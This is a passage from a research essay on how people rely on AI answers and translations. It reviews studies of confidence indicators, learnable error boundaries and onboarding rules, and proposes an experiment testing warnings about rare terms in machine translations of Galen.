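Participants rated the answer and the chatbot from 1 to 5. They then learned whether the answer was right, and rated their trust again.

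The indicators had little effect on how accurate people thought the answers were. Answers shown with high confidence got an average accuracy rating of 3.77, compared with 3.62 for those shown with low confidence. People could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, rating them 3.78 and 3.63 on average. Before people learned which answers were right, they trusted answers with a confidence label or source icons slightly more than answers with a percentage. Afterwards, the type of indicator no longer made a measurable difference to trust, but the difference in trust between right and wrong answers was very large.

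Unsurprisingly, the effect vanished, since a reader who knows that an answer is wrong no longer needs an indicator. The effect was also small before the reader knew, which is more discouraging because that is when the reader has to decide what to do.

Warren and colleagues paired high- and low-confidence indicators equally with right and wrong answers, so the indicators carried no information about correctness. A low-confidence indicator still lowered the ratings of right and wrong answers by similar amounts, and participants evidently didn't know enough to overrule it. A display that is often wrong will therefore also lower trust in good answers. Errors shown with high confidence damaged trust the most after participants learned which answers were right.

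Interviews with eight users aged 16 to 29 suggest that the effects are weak partly because people interpret confidence scores differently. Some thought 85 percent confidence meant an 85 percent chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant that 85 percent of the answer was accurate, or that 85 percent of it matched the source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check again. Several switched between meanings during a single interview.

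A rare-term ratio would be at least as easy to misread. A reader told that a passage scores 40 percent might conclude that 40 percent of the translation is wrong, or that the translation has a 40 percent chance of containing an error. In the Galen study, all six translations of passages that scored that high contained a critical error.

Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. Their own experiment can't show whether the same thing happened, because it measured people's opinions of one screenshot, not whether they acted on the advice.

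### Error boundaries that people can learn

People can learn where a system fails if the pattern is simple enough and they get feedback. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this with a game set on an assembly line. For each object, an AI called Marvin recommended whether to label it defective. The player could accept the recommendation or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16, and pressing the button earned nothing, so accepting made money on average only if Marvin was more than 80 percent likely to be right.

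The players couldn't judge the objects themselves, so they could earn money only by learning Marvin's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. In one version, Marvin failed on small circles. One player first learned to override it on small red circles, and later on small blue ones. By about the 45th round it was clear that colour didn't matter, and the player made few mistakes after that.

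Bansal and colleagues varied the boundary, with 25 players for each version. Players earned more when one condition described the failures, such as "red and square", than when there were two, such as "red and square, or small and circle". They generally earned less when the objects had more features, because there were more possible patterns.

The most important result for rarity warnings is about boundaries that aren't clean:

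| Marvin's error rate inside the boundary | Outside it | What players learned |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 85% or 70% | 0% | Correct choices became steadily more common |
| 85% | 15% | Correct choices stayed close to 50% |

In every version, the best strategy was to override Marvin inside the boundary and accept its advice outside. But when Marvin also made errors outside, accepting its advice there earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when it made none, so players had much weaker evidence that accepting was the right choice.

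The Galen translations are very similar to the version that players couldn't learn. Critical errors occurred in 87 percent of the translations with a rare-term ratio above 0.20 and in 18 percent of those below it. A reader would therefore probably struggle to find this boundary, even if an expert marked every translation immediately. The Pali boundary would be even harder to find, because major errors are uncommon on both sides of it.

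The game's results may also make learning look easier than it is. Bansal and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove careless ones, but this may also have removed people who tried and failed to find the pattern.

### The case for stating the boundary

If readers can't discover for themselves where a model is unreliable, a notice can tell them, for example "unreliable on passages full of rare drug names". Readers can often see whether the notice applies, since a passage full of rare drug names looks like one in English too. The notice also shows which part of the text to doubt, and has no percentage to misinterpret. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes notices of this kind, which describe how well a system performs on particular groups of cases.

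The notice may also suggest that answers without it are safe. For Pali, the word "unreliable" would be too strong even for the most novel fifth of inputs. A more accurate notice would give both rates: "about 1 in 14 translations like this one has a major error, compared with 1 in 53 of the others".

A stated boundary also goes out of date when the model changes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that an update should stay compatible with what users have learned to expect. Bansal and colleagues report from related work that an update can make a system more accurate and still lead to worse decisions, because the system makes new errors where people had learned to trust it. A warning about drug names would have to change with each new translation model, and readers would have to notice the change.

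### Teaching people when to rely on a model

The players in the assembly-line game learned from experience. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, instead taught people explicit rules, which they derived in three steps:

1. They recorded how people performed with and without an AI system.
2. An algorithm found groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little.
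3. A language model described each group in words, such as driving on a clear highway at night.

In each lesson, the participant first tried an example, then learned the right answer, read the rule for that group of cases, and saw how often people and the AI got those cases right. Whenever a new case matched a rule, some participants also got a recommendation to use or ignore the AI.

One task was to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs, and the other was to answer multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. About 50 people took part in each condition of the first task. These are the percentages of correct answers:

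| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| Person alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| Person with AI | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| With lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| With lessons and recommendations | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| With recommendations only | 81.4 | 69.8 |

The lessons improved accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points, but it isn't clear that the written rules were responsible. Another group, which practised on examples with feedback but no rules, scored 80.4 percent, compared with 82.6 percent for the group that had the lessons. With so few people, that difference could easily be chance.

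On exam questions, the lessons made no difference, and recommendations without lessons seemed to do harm. People who got only the recommendations took the AI's answer less often (34 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent) and spent about six seconds longer on each question. The drop in accuracy from 75.0 to 69.8 percent could be chance (p = 0.10 after correction for multiple tests), but it is what one would expect if people were rejecting correct answers. GPT-3.5 was 20 percentage points more accurate than people working alone, so someone who ignored its answer would often replace it with a worse one.

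Some evidence suggests that people do better when they know where an AI is weak and where it is strong. In an earlier study that Mozannar and colleagues describe, participants had to put the AI's weak and strong areas into words themselves. Only half did so accurately, and they performed significantly better than the others.

Experts can also write the rules for when to trust a model. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Liao and colleagues (2022) had people define the cases in which a content-moderation model could be trusted, and found the approach promising in a randomised experiment. For Galen, one specialist could write such a rule for many later readers.

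Showing people a model's weaknesses can make them trust it less. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) reports a study of 234 people that tested whether debugging an AI system would help them judge when to rely on it. They relied on it less afterwards, but not more appropriately. The researchers suspect that seeing the system's weaknesses so early discouraged people from using its advice. A warning that a model may mistranslate rare drug names might discourage people less if it came with examples of ordinary passages that the model translated well.

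### Who can act on a warning

Knowing the subject protects people from bad advice, but mainly when they already know the answer. Jones and colleagues combined their experiments to estimate how often a chatbot would win people over at different levels of confidence:

| Participant's first answer | 50 percent confident | 90 percent confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 82% | 60% |
| Wrong | 83% | 77% |

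A specialist will therefore probably catch a mistranslation of a familiar Greek term, but may be no better than anyone else at catching a mistranslation of a disputed one.

Someone who reads Greek can look up a flagged term, correct the translation or mark the meaning as disputed. A list of the rare words is more useful to this reader than a score for the passage, because it shows which words to check first.

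A historian of medicine who doesn't read Greek can do less, but the list still helps if it gives each Greek word beside its English translation. The historian can search for the word in scholarship on ancient drugs, or send a specialist six words to check instead of a whole page. A historian who knows pharmacy may also notice that a recipe makes no sense, but won't be able to tell from that which word is wrong.

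A general reader who is warned about an answer can only respond by setting it aside or asking someone. If nobody is available to ask, many will use the answer anyway, like the museum visitors who used doubtful translations because they had no alternative. A warning for these readers should therefore come with an action they can take, such as pressing a button that sends the passage to a specialist.

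People report more cautious habits than they show in experiments. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. About a tenth said they adjusted their trust to the situation. One respondent said they would never trust ChatGPT on important, complex questions, especially in unfamiliar areas. But among those who had noticed hallucinations, 58 percent had recognised them mainly by the poor quality of the content, which is not apparent in a fluent mistranslation.

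### Testing a warning about rare terms

There appears to be no published experiment on how people respond to a warning based on how rare the input is. The closest work is by Mozannar and colleagues, whose rules describe types of input but can also depend on the AI's answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) compares earlier studies by the cue they gave users, such as an explanation or a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. It classifies even that general notice as a cue about the output.

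A direct test could use passages of Galen that experts have already marked. Each passage would need a sound translation and a faulty one, which an expert could produce by correcting the model's errors. Some passages would be rich in rare terms and others not, and each participant would see only one version of a passage. Researchers would assign participants at random to five groups:

| Group | What readers see |
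|---|---|
| 1 | No warning |
| 2 | A notice on every passage that translations may contain errors |
| 3 | A notice on passages rich in rare terms that the model often mistranslates such terms |
| 4 | The same notice on the same number of passages, chosen at random |
| 5 | The notice from group 3, with the rare terms marked in the Greek and the English |

Comparing groups 3 and 4 would show whether a warning has to be in the right place or any warning makes people more careful. Group 5 would show whether marking the terms helps people find errors or just makes them reject more. Half the participants should read Greek and half should be historians who don't, and the results for each half should be separate.

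Participants should have to use the translations, for example to name the ingredients of a plaster. For each passage, they would choose to accept the translation, look something up or send the passage to an expert. They would have a limited number of expert requests and face a penalty for errors. They shouldn't learn the right answers until the end, because real readers wouldn't have those answers while working.

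Studies should use what people do as their main outcome. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, points out that trust ratings may capture only how people perceive a system. It also finds that studies have concentrated on overreliance and somewhat neglected underreliance, in which people ignore good advice. Both can be common at once. In one test in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), the overreliance rate was 35 percent and the underreliance rate was 41 percent. Asking people to rate their trust barely changed either rate, so researchers could probably collect ratings as well without distorting the results.

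A successful warning would reduce acceptance of bad translations without reducing acceptance of good ones. These hypothetical results show the difference:

| Result | Good translations accepted | Bad translations accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 85% | 60% | 25 points |
| Warning that makes people distrust everything | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| Warning that improves judgement | 84% | 40% | 44 points |

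The first warning prevents errors only by making people reject good and bad translations alike. A rarity warning is the same whether a passage is translated well or badly, so among flagged passages it can widen the gap between how often readers accept good and bad translations only if it prompts them to check something, such as a term in a dictionary. Across a whole book, it can also help by making readers more cautious where errors are more common.

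The benefit of that caution depends heavily on the error rate. Suppose a warning makes people reject an extra 30 percent of flagged translations, regardless of quality. In the most novel fifth of the Pali collection, they would reject about 199 translations with major errors and 2,590 without, or 13 good ones for every bad one. For Galen passages with a ratio of at least 0.20, they would reject more than six bad translations for every good one. An experiment with equal numbers of good and bad translations would give a misleading total, so researchers should weight the results by the error rates of the text they have in mind.

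The experiment also has to measure how often readers accept bad translations of passages that carry no warning. If group 3 accepts more of these than group 1 does, readers are taking the absence of a warning as a sign of safety, which offsets some of the benefit of the warnings.

Showing that a warning does no harm takes more data than showing that it helps. Each group would need about 170 judgements of bad translations to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 60 to 45 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Each group would need about 630 judgements of good translations to rule out a 5-point fall in acceptance from 85 percent. The real numbers would be higher, because one reader's judgements tend to resemble each other, and so few people read Greek that each would have to judge many passages.
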